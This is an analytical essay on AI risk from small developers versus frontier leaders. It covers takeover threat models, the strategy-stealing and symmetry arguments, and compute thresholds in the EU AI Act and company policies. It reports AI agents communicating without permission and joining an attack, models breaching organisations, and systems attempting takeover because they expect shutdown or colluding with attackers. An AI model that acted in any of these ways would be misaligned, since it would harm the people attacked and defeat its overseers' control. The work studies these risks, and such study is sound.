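A design on a computer is still far from a weapon. Experts did the bacteriophage work, and their viruses infect bacteria, not people. Making and testing any more dangerous design would also take the practical skills that most of the novices in the trial lacked. For specialised models, the scarce resources are good data and laboratory skill, so limits on large training runs would do little to control these models.

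## A misaligned system built by a small developer

In the tests on software and disease, a person set out to do harm and used the AI system as a tool. A small developer could also build a system that pursues harmful aims nobody gave it, and the developer's good intentions would not protect people from that system.

This possibility strengthens the absolute view in one respect. Few people want to kill on a large scale, which is a major reason to think that *p*, the yearly chance that a given holder causes a catastrophe, is low. But misalignment requires only a careless developer, and carelessness is much more common than murderous intent. Checking customers and training a system to refuse malicious requests don't help in this case, because nobody makes a malicious request.

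But the relative view also has some support here. A system that tries to take control of the world has to overcome everyone who resists, so how capable it must be depends on their means of resisting. The same system might overpower a society with no other advanced AI but fail in one with many stronger systems. The harm threshold for a takeover can therefore rise as defenders improve, unlike the threshold for a harm such as poisoning one person.

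### Why one careless project might be enough

Yudkowsky gives the best-known version of the absolute argument in *AGI Ruin*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A misaligned system above some level of capability would kill everybody, so its developers could not learn from the mistake and try again.
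2. AI chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so weaker and weaker groups become able to build such a system. Yudkowsky expects five other actors to have the capability two years after the leader.
3. If the leader refrains, or builds only weak and safe systems, one of the others will build the dangerous one.
4. Somebody therefore has to use an early, powerful, aligned system to stop everyone else.

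Yudkowsky calls this last step a "pivotal act". His example is to "burn all GPUs", or destroy the world's AI processors. He doesn't recommend this, but he thinks a real pivotal act would need only slightly less power. He also denies that a system too weak to be dangerous could stop all the others, which he calls a "pivotal weak act". If a weak system could do it, he argues, people could probably do it already. The leader would therefore have to run a system capable of killing everybody and rely on its design to prevent that.

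In this argument, a lead helps only by giving the leader time before others catch up. Two years may be an overestimate, since open-weight models trail the frontier by two to eight months on most measures, though nobody can measure the lag for a capability that doesn't yet exist. The first premise is more doubtful because it treats the level of capability needed to kill everybody as fixed. If stronger defenders raise that level, a group that matches the leader's old system may not have reached it.

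Pivotal acts also create a political problem. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, points out in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that a company able to destroy every chip could also dictate terms to every government. Governments would treat such a company as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks ordinary policy, such as persuading states to restrict powerful computers, is more likely to succeed than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of survival implies.

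### A contest against everyone else

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that AI systems could well disempower humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that people would have very little chance of keeping control if extremely powerful misaligned systems were already running somewhere. He disagrees about what the rest of the world would look like by then.

Christiano expects AI systems to get better at research gradually, so slightly weaker systems will exist before any that could easily overpower humanity. By then, the weaker systems will either have caused a catastrophe in some less dramatic way or have greatly advanced human science and technology. If they are aligned, they can speed up alignment research and produce convincing evidence of the danger. They can also use up the "free energy", or unclaimed opportunities, on which a misaligned system might otherwise grow, such as poorly secured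 computers, work that nobody else can do cheaply, and military technology that nobody has countered. Many ordinary improvements could then take the place of one pivotal act.

The more general form of this idea is Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from game theory. In symmetric games where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy. Christiano's looser version says that people with aligned systems can do whatever a misaligned system can do to gain influence, with similar returns on the resources they start with, so if they start with most of the world's resources, they should keep most of them.

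A simple calculation shows how much depends on the similar returns. Let *m* be the misaligned system's share of the world's resources, and suppose those resources grow faster than everyone else's by a factor of *k* each year. The ratio of its resources to everyone else's then grows by *k* a year, and it holds half of the total after

t = ln((1 − m) / m) / ln k

| Starting share | k = 1 | k = 1.1 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 10 |
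|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Never | 48 years | 11 years | 6.6 years | 2 years |
| 0.1% | Never | 72 years | 17 years | 10 years | 3 years |

A small system with the same returns as larger ones stays small, but if it has persistently higher returns, starting ten times smaller delays it by only a few years in most cases. A small developer's system would usually have lower returns than the leaders' systems, because the leaders have better models and more chips. This favours the relative view. However, returns also depend on what each side is willing to do, so a system that steals and commits fraud may grow faster than an equally capable one that doesn't.

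Holden Karnofsky describes the same contest as a race through a minefield in which one explosion endangers every racer. He divides developers into cautious and incautious ones, and hopes the cautious ones together will always be powerful enough to contain the others. They have to keep up, because if they stopped developing AI, incautious developers would end up with the strongest systems. But they must also go slowly enough not to set off a mine themselves. Karnofsky would worry even if making a system safe took only 10% more effort, because some of the many developers might not make that effort.

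Karnofsky wants cautious developers to deploy safe systems quickly, so that it is harder for dangerous ones to break into computers, make money or win allies. He also wants governments to monitor for dangerous projects. The strategy in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's "AI for AI safety" depends on a period in which AI systems are capable enough to greatly improve safety work but not yet capable enough to disempower people who take reasonable precautions. A long lead helps much more if the leader uses it during that period to work on protection than if the leader only builds a stronger system.

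### Whether a weak system can guard against a strong one

Carlsmith's approach would be much easier if harmless systems could provide the protection. Chris van Merwijk, an AI safety researcher, doubts that they can. His symmetry thesis is that defensive systems can protect the world indefinitely from misaligned AI only if they have broadly all the capabilities that the attacking systems could use against it. They may need more or less of each capability than the attackers do, and may need other capabilities as well.

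Van Merwijk supports the thesis mainly with analogies. Officers who prevent terrorism have to understand how terrorists operate, and computer security specialists need much the same knowledge as hackers. He thinks the thesis is only roughly right and names an exception himself. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, as the developers of the seL4 operating-system kernel did, and this takes different skills from breaking into a computer. The masks, air filters and backup generators that Toner and Bernardi recommend are further exceptions, because they work without AI.

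Van Merwijk's thesis differs from the strategy-stealing assumption, though the two are easy to confuse. The strategy-stealing assumption is about how much influence defenders could keep if they had the attacker's capabilities. Van Merwijk says they can't manage without those capabilities. If both are right, someone has to build an aligned system with world-threatening abilities before a careless developer builds a misaligned one. Under the relative view, the leader would then have to take the risk described by the absolute view.

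The exceptions suggest that this conclusion is too strong for a small developer's system, at least at first. Proven software and ordinary physical security might stop a system that trails the frontier and has to hack to get resources, but they seem less likely to stop one that can invent methods nobody has prepared for.

### Harm without superiority

Strategy-stealing applies to contests over influence, where rivals can protect their share of the economy by copying whatever a system does to get rich. But responding to a pandemic by releasing another would protect nobody. Weapons that could devastate civilisation already exist, and societies have survived partly because the people who hold them have chosen not to use them. A misaligned system that doesn't need a habitable world might lack that restraint.

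Competition between states may not provide the missing protection. Great powers spend heavily to defend against spies because spying is useful to their rivals. No great power wants a disease that kills everybody, so ordinary rivalry gives them less reason to build protection against one.

A system would still have practical reasons not to destroy its surroundings. It runs on chips and electricity that people produce, and if it killed them before it could replace their work, it would soon stop running. This should deter a careful system for as long as it depends on people, but it would not deter a careless one. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Barten and Martin (2025) separate a slow takeover, in which a system gains trust and resources for years before it strikes, from a "blitz" soon after its creation. They give several reasons why a system might attempt a blitz with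 little chance of success:

- It expects its developers to shut it down or replace it, so waiting gains it nothing.
- It has a misaligned goal that doesn't require control of the world.
- It misjudges its chances.

All of these apply especially to a small developer's system. It will soon be obsolete, it plans less well than the best systems, and it may not understand how outmatched it is. The most likely result is an attack that fails to take control. Such an attack could give everyone else a useful warning, but it could also kill many people first.

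Barten and Martin then ask when several imperfect defenses add up to a good one. In the "Swiss cheese" approach, each layer of protection has holes, but an attacker has to get through every layer. They also state what they call the single domain theorem, which says that defense as a whole has failed if attackers can win in even one field where winning is enough for a takeover. This is true by definition, but it has an important numerical consequence.

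Suppose a system could take over by any of five routes, each protected by three independent layers of defense that each stop 80% of attempts. An attack on one route succeeds 0.8% of the time, and a system that tries all five succeeds about 4% of the time. If one route has only one layer, the overall figure rises to 23%. Strengthening the defenses on the other four routes would hardly change it.

Barten and Martin judge that biology currently favours attackers strongly, that cybersecurity favours them moderately, and that the balance in physical defence depends on the situation. They call these ratings speculative, give little evidence for them, and acknowledge that AI helped write parts of the essay, so the ratings deserve less weight than the structure of the argument. They conclude that the overall balance is uncertain, and that a world with many AI developers could face an existential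 threat even if researchers learned how to align AI, because some developers might not use the technique and others might want their system to take over.

### Guards that have to wait

An aligned system also has to obey its operators, who must obey the law. Barten and Martin consider the legal forms a defensive system might take. A security company can protect its clients' computers but has few powers outside them. A police force can act more widely, but only within its own territory and usually only after somebody breaks the law. An army or a secret service can act abroad, but risks starting a war. None of them could easily stop a small developer's system that had so far done nothing illegal, especially if its owner denied it was dangerous.

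A misaligned system has no such limits, but it lacks some advantages of legitimate defenders, who can get money openly, broadcast warnings, ask the authorities for help and call on people who trust them. Governments could also give defensive systems more powers, but Barten and Martin warn that looser rules would create their own dangers.

Public trust is another constraint. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is pessimistic about good systems stopping bad ones, partly because people may not trust the good ones enough to let them act. That distrust would often be reasonable, because a system powerful enough to police every computer could do great damage if its developers had misjudged it.

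Responsible developers therefore test a system before they use it, which takes time. If testing takes V months and a small developer that skips it trails by T months, the defenders' head start is T − V months. With a six-month lag and four months of testing, they have two months. If testing takes eight months with the same lag, the small developer puts an equally capable system into use two months before the leader does. The leader may have older systems in use by then, but its most capable one, on which the relative view relies, is still being tested.

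### The strongest systems as guardians

Events in 2026 gave some evidence about whether the leading companies' best systems could be guardians. METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face, published in August, found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had communicated with one another without permission and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed, also in July, that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In September OpenAI shelved the planned public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

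None of these cases was an attempt to take over the world. METR thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how their evaluation worked, and the systems were doing security tests that involved attacking. Although the incidents are weak evidence that the systems seek power, they are strong evidence that developers could not rely on the systems to stay within bounds. A guardian would need that reliability because it would have wide access to other people's computers.

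The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra worked, and OpenAI did what a cautious developer should by shelving a model it couldn't trust. But this also made its newest system unavailable for general defensive use. A small developer with a similar system might have run no such tests.

An unreliable guardian also becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Fogelson and colleagues suggest measuring misalignment by expected harm, H = ε × r^t, where ε is how often a system misbehaves, *r* is the factor by which the harm from each case grows every year, and *t* is the number of years. If misbehaviour became half as frequent each year but each case did three times as much harm, expected harm would still grow by 50% a year. A leading system that rarely misbehaves could therefore be more dangerous than a small developer's system that often does.

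Having several guardians watch one another helps only if they fail in different ways. The attack that so many agents joined shows that systems from the same company can go wrong together. Different companies' systems also learn from similar text with similar methods, and a model distilled from another may copy its faults. A guardian might therefore share the flaw that makes a small developer's system dangerous. In the worst case, it would judge the attacker's behaviour acceptable, or would cooperate with the attacker.

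People would have to notice such a failure, and that may become harder. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes a world that humans find hard to follow because its AI systems are numerous, think quickly, and know far more than any person about the fields they work in. If these systems also automate the work of understanding a field well enough to deploy AI in it, the people in charge will know less about what the AI systems protecting them are doing.

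### Average, best and worst alignment

How much one small developer's carelessness matters depends on how the alignment of many systems combines into one outcome. There are three simple possibilities.

If any capable system can destroy civilisation on its own, the outcome depends on the **worst-aligned** system. If influence stays proportional to resources, as the strategy-stealing assumption implies, the outcome depends on the **average** alignment of all systems, weighted by the resources each controls. If one aligned system can restrain all the others, the **best-aligned** system is enough, provided that it is also strong and in use.

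Suppose there are *n* equally powerful systems above the relevant threshold, each with an independent 10% chance of being misaligned. The results are very different:

| What decides the outcome | Measure of danger | 5 systems | 50 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | Chance that at least one is misaligned | 41% | 99.5% |
| Average | Expected share of power in misaligned systems | 10% | 10% |
| Best | Chance that all are misaligned | 0.001% | Almost zero |

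Additional developers make the world much more dangerous if the outcome depends on the worst system, and safer if it depends on the best. Yudkowsky assumes that it depends on the worst system until a pivotal act makes it depend on the best one instead. Christiano assumes that it depends on something closer to the average, which makes a small developer nearly irrelevant because its system controls so little. Buterin's wish to spread AI widely is sensible if the outcome depends on the average or best system, but reckless if it depends on the worst.

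The assumption of independence matters here too. If all the systems use the same methods and would therefore share any flaw, there is a 10% chance that every one is misaligned, whichever rule applies and however many systems there are. A diverse group of developers would avoid this shared failure, but would probably include a few that are less careful than the rest.

How much a small developer's misaligned system matters is likely to depend on the field. In earning money or doing research, its influence would be proportional to its resources. In a field where one success is enough for catastrophe, it would be as dangerous as any other system once it was capable enough to succeed. Better defenses in that field would therefore reduce the danger from misalignment even without improving any system's aims.

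### When AI systems do the research

All these comparisons assume that developers keep roughly their present order, but AI systems that speed up AI research could change it. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky discusses how AI systems no smarter than humans might take over. He also discusses a population explosion of AI workers, which leading companies would get first. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each company's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a couple of years as AI takes over research and engineering.

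How much this widens the lead depends on a feedback loop. Better AI helps researchers find better algorithms, which in turn produce better AI. Tom Cunningham and colleagues, writing in September 2026 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, say that AI progress has a "self-sustaining acceleration" if it would speed up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Their condition is

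return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI from better algorithms > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. If the product of the terms is above 1, each round of improvement makes the next one faster. If it is below 1, the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than the help that better AI provides in finding them.

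Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the product reaches 1 when a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI has helped engineers, they put the actual gain per point at about 9% since coding agents appeared, which makes the product roughly 0.6. The feedback was therefore not self-sustaining, though they found it was getting stronger. Both figures are rough, partly because no company has published how much of its computing goes to running AI researchers, and engineers' reports may not reflect real gains in productivity. In a July note about the paper for METR (2026), two of its authors wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

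Other forecasts differ widely. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy that fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and finds that growth becomes explosive within six years. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts progress closer to a straight line, because adding more agents to a problem produces more repetition and waste.

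Acceleration would favour the leader most if only the leader had it. Suppose two developers' algorithms both improve tenfold a year, and then automation doubles the leader's pace on a logarithmic scale, to a hundredfold a year. The gap in efficiency then grows tenfold in a year, even if both train with the same chips. Having more compute for experiments could widen the leader's advantage. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. A small developer with thousands of AI researchers but few chips would be unable to test most of their ideas.

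The same technology could help a follower that mainly lacks skilled people. A group that could never hire a thousand engineers could rent or download AI ones, and the leader's better models would speed up its rivals' work. The leader might also stall. Cunningham and colleagues show how AI could produce a brief "growth spurt" by improving only one part of training. Suppose two necessary parts each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. Total compute falls only by about half, and further work on that part saves almost nothing. Followers could then catch up while the leader looks for a way to improve the other part.

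Supporters of the absolute view worry most that a small group will find a better method and overtake everyone before others notice. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the lack of warning more plausible. It describes a "reproduction number" for AI research, similar to the one for a disease, and finds that it can rise above 1 before any acceleration becomes visible. Crossing that threshold also doesn't require any particular level of capability. But this is a theoretical result, and it doesn't show that a small group is likely to get there first. Christiano notes that Yudkowsky had expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry, and counts that prediction against him. On the present evidence, automated research seems more likely to widen the leader's advantage than to reverse it.

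A wider lead in AI research would not necessarily improve protection. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter in the rest of the economy. Algorithms are easy to test automatically, so AI could speed up work on them while other work continued at its old pace. The leader might then be years ahead in designing AI systems but only slightly better at securing hospitals or keeping its own systems aligned.

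### Systems that copy themselves

A small developer's budget limits the system it can train, but a misaligned system might later get more computing power for itself. AISI has tested the skills a system would need to copy itself and keep the copies running. In its 2025 study *RepliBench*, the best model had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but on only 9 of the 20 when researchers used the hardest versions. Models did worse at passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that the models it tested posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the best models' success rate on simplified tasks of this kind at about 60%, up from 5% in 2023.

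These were separate tasks in controlled conditions. To escape, a system would have to complete the whole sequence while people tried to stop it, so a 60% score doesn't mean it would escape 60% of the time. The models tested are older than the leading systems of 2026, so the scores probably understate what those systems can do.

Even a system that could copy itself would not necessarily spread. Suppose each copy makes *r* new ones, on average, before somebody finds it and shuts it down. If *r* is 0.8, ten original copies lead to about 50 altogether and then die out. If *r* is 1.2, the newest generation has over 380 copies after 20 rounds. As with an outbreak of disease, defenders can stop the spread by removing copies faster than they multiply, even if they can't prevent every copy. Stronger monitoring systems could help if the owners of poorly secured computers use them, which supports the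 relative view.

A capable system's size makes it easier to find. The best open models need a cluster of processors to run well, so their copies can't hide on ordinary home computers. A smaller system could run on many more machines, though it would be less capable. As efficiency improves, a system of a given ability will run on cheaper and more common hardware, and defenders will have more places to search.

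## How laws and company policies measure the danger

Regulators cannot test every model, so laws rely on measures that are easier to observe, usually the compute used to train a model and the size of the company that developed it. Each measure favours one view of the danger, whether or not the law's drafters intended it.

### Fixed compute thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that regulators like to use compute as a measure because large training runs need a lot of electricity and equipment, governments can restrict the sale of chips, and operations can be counted.

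A fixed threshold of 10^25 operations measures the computation used to train a model. It doesn't depend on how other systems perform, but it isn't a measure of absolute capability either, because developers can train a more capable model with the same amount of computation each year.

At first, such a line covers only the leaders. No model in Epoch AI's database of notable models had passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2022, and only four had by the end of 2023. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) give a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 103 to 306, and 81 above 10^26. They assumed that the compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, that 30% to 40% of it goes into training models for release, and that this portion is split among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023.

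The table compares their median forecast with the compute needed to match a model that took 10^25 operations to train in 2024, if algorithms improve sixfold a year. The figures for new models are approximate because they are differences between the yearly totals.

| End of year | Models above 10^25, total | New that year | Compute to match the 2024 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 22 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
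| 2026 | 77 | 32 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 2027 | 117 | 40 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 2028 | 165 | 48 | 7.7 × 10^21 |

The threshold therefore covers a growing number of models while missing ever cheaper ones that can do the same things. Suppose a small developer can afford 10^22 operations when a leader trains a dangerous model with 10^25, and hardware improves 1.4-fold a year. The small developer can match that model after about 3.2 years, but it would need more than 20 years to afford 10^25 operations. It could therefore have the dangerous capability for about 17 years without the threshold applying to it.

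A group that modifies someone else's model needs even less compute. Ansari adds that regulators rely on developers' own figures and cannot independently check whether someone has avoided a threshold through distillation, fine-tuning or splitting up a training run.

European officials can correct some of this by changing the threshold, though the Act has no automatic formula for doing so, or by designating a model that falls below it. However, the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The threshold is therefore an absolute number based on a relative definition, which a cheap copy of an old but dangerous model would not obviously meet.

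### Thresholds that follow the frontier

Kumar and Manning also consider thresholds tied to the largest training run so far. A regulator might look up that run every three months and cover any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. They expect such a rule to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028.

Comparing 15 models with 165 would exaggerate the difference, because 165 is a running total. In 2028 alone, the fixed threshold would cover about 48 new models, roughly three times as many as the moving one, which is still a big difference for a regulator with limited staff.

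A threshold that rises with the frontier stays manageable because it stops covering older capabilities. If the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.5-fold a year, the threshold will exceed the compute used for today's frontier model after about 18 months. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice between a fixed and a moving threshold depends partly on whether the risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from the amount relative to the frontier.

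A threshold set relative to the best models suits a policy meant to keep a country ahead. The Biden administration designed its AI Diffusion Framework to keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI, but the framework used a fixed threshold, controlling models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Many of the 81 models forecast to exceed that threshold by 2028 would have been too far behind the best systems to give anybody a lead.

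The disagreement also affects whether regulators should raise or lower a fixed threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 operations and review it periodically. That would reduce the number of models to supervise, but on the absolute view the threshold should fall. The EU would have had to lower it to about 4.6 × 10^22 by 2026 to keep covering what 10^25 operations could achieve in 2023, with algorithms improving sixfold a year. That is over 2,000 times lower than the proposed figure. A threshold that low would also be very hard to administer, since 54 models in Epoch AI's database had already passed 10^23 by the end of 2023.

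### Revenue thresholds

Illinois' SB 315 includes a company-size threshold of $500 million in revenue. Revenue is a worse guide to danger than compute is. A company can earn that much from harmless products, and a group can build a dangerous system without selling anything.

The case for a revenue test is mainly practical. A large company can afford auditors, has many users and is more likely to have a model near the frontier. Similarly, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must justify the safety of their models, and that these bodies try to spare smaller developers "unnecessary compliance burden".

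Whether the burden is unnecessary depends on how one measures danger. If danger is relative, the exemption makes sense, because a company with little revenue probably has an outdated system that others can contain. If danger is absolute, the exemption excuses the developers who become dangerous as costs fall. Within a few years, the small developer in the earlier worked example could train a billion-dollar system on a budget of $1 million, and it might still have no revenue. A company that gives away an open-weight model may also earn little from it, even if many people download it.

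Legislators could reduce the problem by exempting small companies from most of the paperwork but still requiring them to report dangerous capabilities. Legislators would have to rely on those companies to look for such capabilities.

### Why compute limits would have to fall

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett works out what a compute limit would require if the danger depends on what a system can do. He considers an international agreement that bans training runs above a certain size. States would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and verify one another's compliance.

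Such a limit works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and any model that can be trained below the limit is harmless. Better algorithms undermine both conditions, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit and monitoring smaller clusters. Barnett thinks the approach would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics processor could train a dangerous model.

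An illustrative calculation shows how soon that could happen. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations today, and a consumer processor performs 10^14 a second, or about 3 × 10^21 in a year. With hardware improving 1.4-fold a year, one processor could train an equivalent model in a year of running time after

- about 7 years, if algorithms improve 3-fold a year;
- about 5 years, if they improve 6-fold;
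- a little over 3 years, if they improve 16-fold.

The real wait would probably be longer. One consumer processor has too little memory to train a large model efficiently, and Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms have improved less for small training runs.

Other developments could weaken the limit sooner. A group might train one model across many small clusters, each legal, or make a weaker model more capable by letting it run longer. Barnett would therefore restrict research that makes AI more capable in general or makes distributed training easier. Inspectors could track the leading researchers, who are still fairly few, and interview them regularly. Monitoring them would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves, and states might refuse to open classified programmes to inspection.

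He thinks that algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse and that nobody can identify the point after which control is lost, so he recommends starting early with cheaper measures. For example, governments could encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips, which would keep the chips where inspectors can find them.

### What oversight of the leaders still catches

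Rules that cover only the largest developers have some value even if danger depends only on what a system can do, because a regulator who tests those developers' models can learn about a danger before small developers' systems pose it. Kumar and Manning likewise describe compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Testing 15 models a year is feasible, and hospitals, software companies and governments would learn from the results what to prepare for.

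The filter gives a warning, but somebody still has to build the protection. It also works badly when the developers who lead in compute don't also lead in the dangerous skill, as with specialised biological models.

Even close examination may not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which draws on extensive private data from the company, METR agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The time a company and its reviewers spend settling such a question reduces the time left to prepare.

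A law could also be based on capabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety improves as well, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Such a rule could cover a small developer's model without a compute or revenue threshold. But regulators would have to know that a model existed before anyone could test it, so they might still use compute to choose which models to test.

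### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Anthropic's safety policy used to depend mainly on what a model could do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptably low. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the later change, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its main commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

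It did so in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call this the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic argues that if one careful company pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic therefore no longer promises to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what its competitors do.

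It would be easy to read the new policy as a promise to pause only with a significant lead, but the wording is more complicated. The clause about leading applies when two things are true:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or will have one imminently. Roughly, this means a model that could replace all its researchers and engineers, or AI progress at twice the normal rate that is plausibly due to automated research.
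- It has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model".

In that case, Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic must also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and it has not matched them. In other cases, it does not promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" doing so. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

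The policy therefore commits the company to the least when competitors are close behind and at least one of them is careless, which seems the most likely situation. According to WPXI, Amodei thinks that American AI companies usually trail one another by a few months at most, and that they seldom lead Chinese models by more than six months to a year. Clear evidence that nobody will soon catch up would be hard to find. The clause about competitors' safety measures requires strong evidence about every competitor, so one careless company makes it inapplicable. An open-weight developer could have that effect if it reached the same level and counted as a competitor.

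In November 2026 Anthropic came close to the situation these clauses describe. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic said in an amended prospectus of 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research. It based this on what it expected from future models, and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's actions as voluntary and unilateral. Anthropic can evidently be more cautious than its clauses require, but outsiders cannot rely on it to do more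 than it has promised.

Some of Anthropic's commitments still don't depend on what other companies do, such as its plan to maintain or improve its protections against help with known chemical and biological weapons. That fits the evidence from biology, where a competitor's stronger model does little to protect the victims of an attack.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included a clause that made the company's safeguard requirements, rather than any commitment to pause, depend on what other companies did. If another company released a system with similarly dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own requirements. It first had to confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the decision and keep its safeguards stronger than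 the other company's. That last condition would stop two companies with the same policy from undercutting each other indefinitely, but on its own it would let their safeguards fall to just above those of the least careful developer.

### Marginal risk

OpenAI's clause makes sense if danger should be measured by marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends testing models for marginal risk and relates the idea to guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

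CSIS compares a harmful outcome to a gate and an attacker's skills, money and equipment to a ladder, to which a model adds rungs. One more rung may be enough for a state laboratory to reach the gate but leave a novice far below it. An evaluation therefore has to specify the attacker and the step that the model makes easier. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for producing a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. That figure measures planning, and the laboratory trial of novices found no significant improvement in completing the work.

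Marginal risk is a reasonable test for a single release. If anyone can already download a model that gives an attacker the same help, withholding another one protects nobody and deprives honest users of it.

A model's marginal risk depends on which tools count as already available. Suppose a leading company sells access to a model that could help with an attack, but reliably blocks dangerous requests. Six months later, a small developer publishes an equally capable model whose safeguards anyone can remove. The second model doesn't advance the frontier, but it gives attackers a capability they couldn't use before. The marginal risk from a trailing model can therefore be greater than the risk from the leader's model when it first came out.

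A series of acceptable releases can also add up to an unacceptable risk. Suppose a novice with the best available tools has a 2% chance of completing some dangerous project, and companies accept any release that raises this chance by no more than a tenth. The chance could reach 5.2% after ten such releases and 13.5% after twenty, nearly seven times the original figure. Every release would pass because each company compares its model only with the previous one. The releases can come from many different companies, so the chance can rise this far without any one company causing much of the increase. The starting point for the next comparison also rarely falls, because nobody can withdraw a published model.

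A company can measure the accumulated danger by comparing each model with the AI available at a fixed date. Anthropic does this in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which covers models that can replace scarce human experts. To judge how much those experts would otherwise be needed, it suggests imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023. But this comparison could also lead a company to withhold a model that gives attackers nothing they can't already get from existing tools. Today's tools are therefore the better comparison for deciding whether to release one more model, while a government deciding how much protection to build should use the earlier date.
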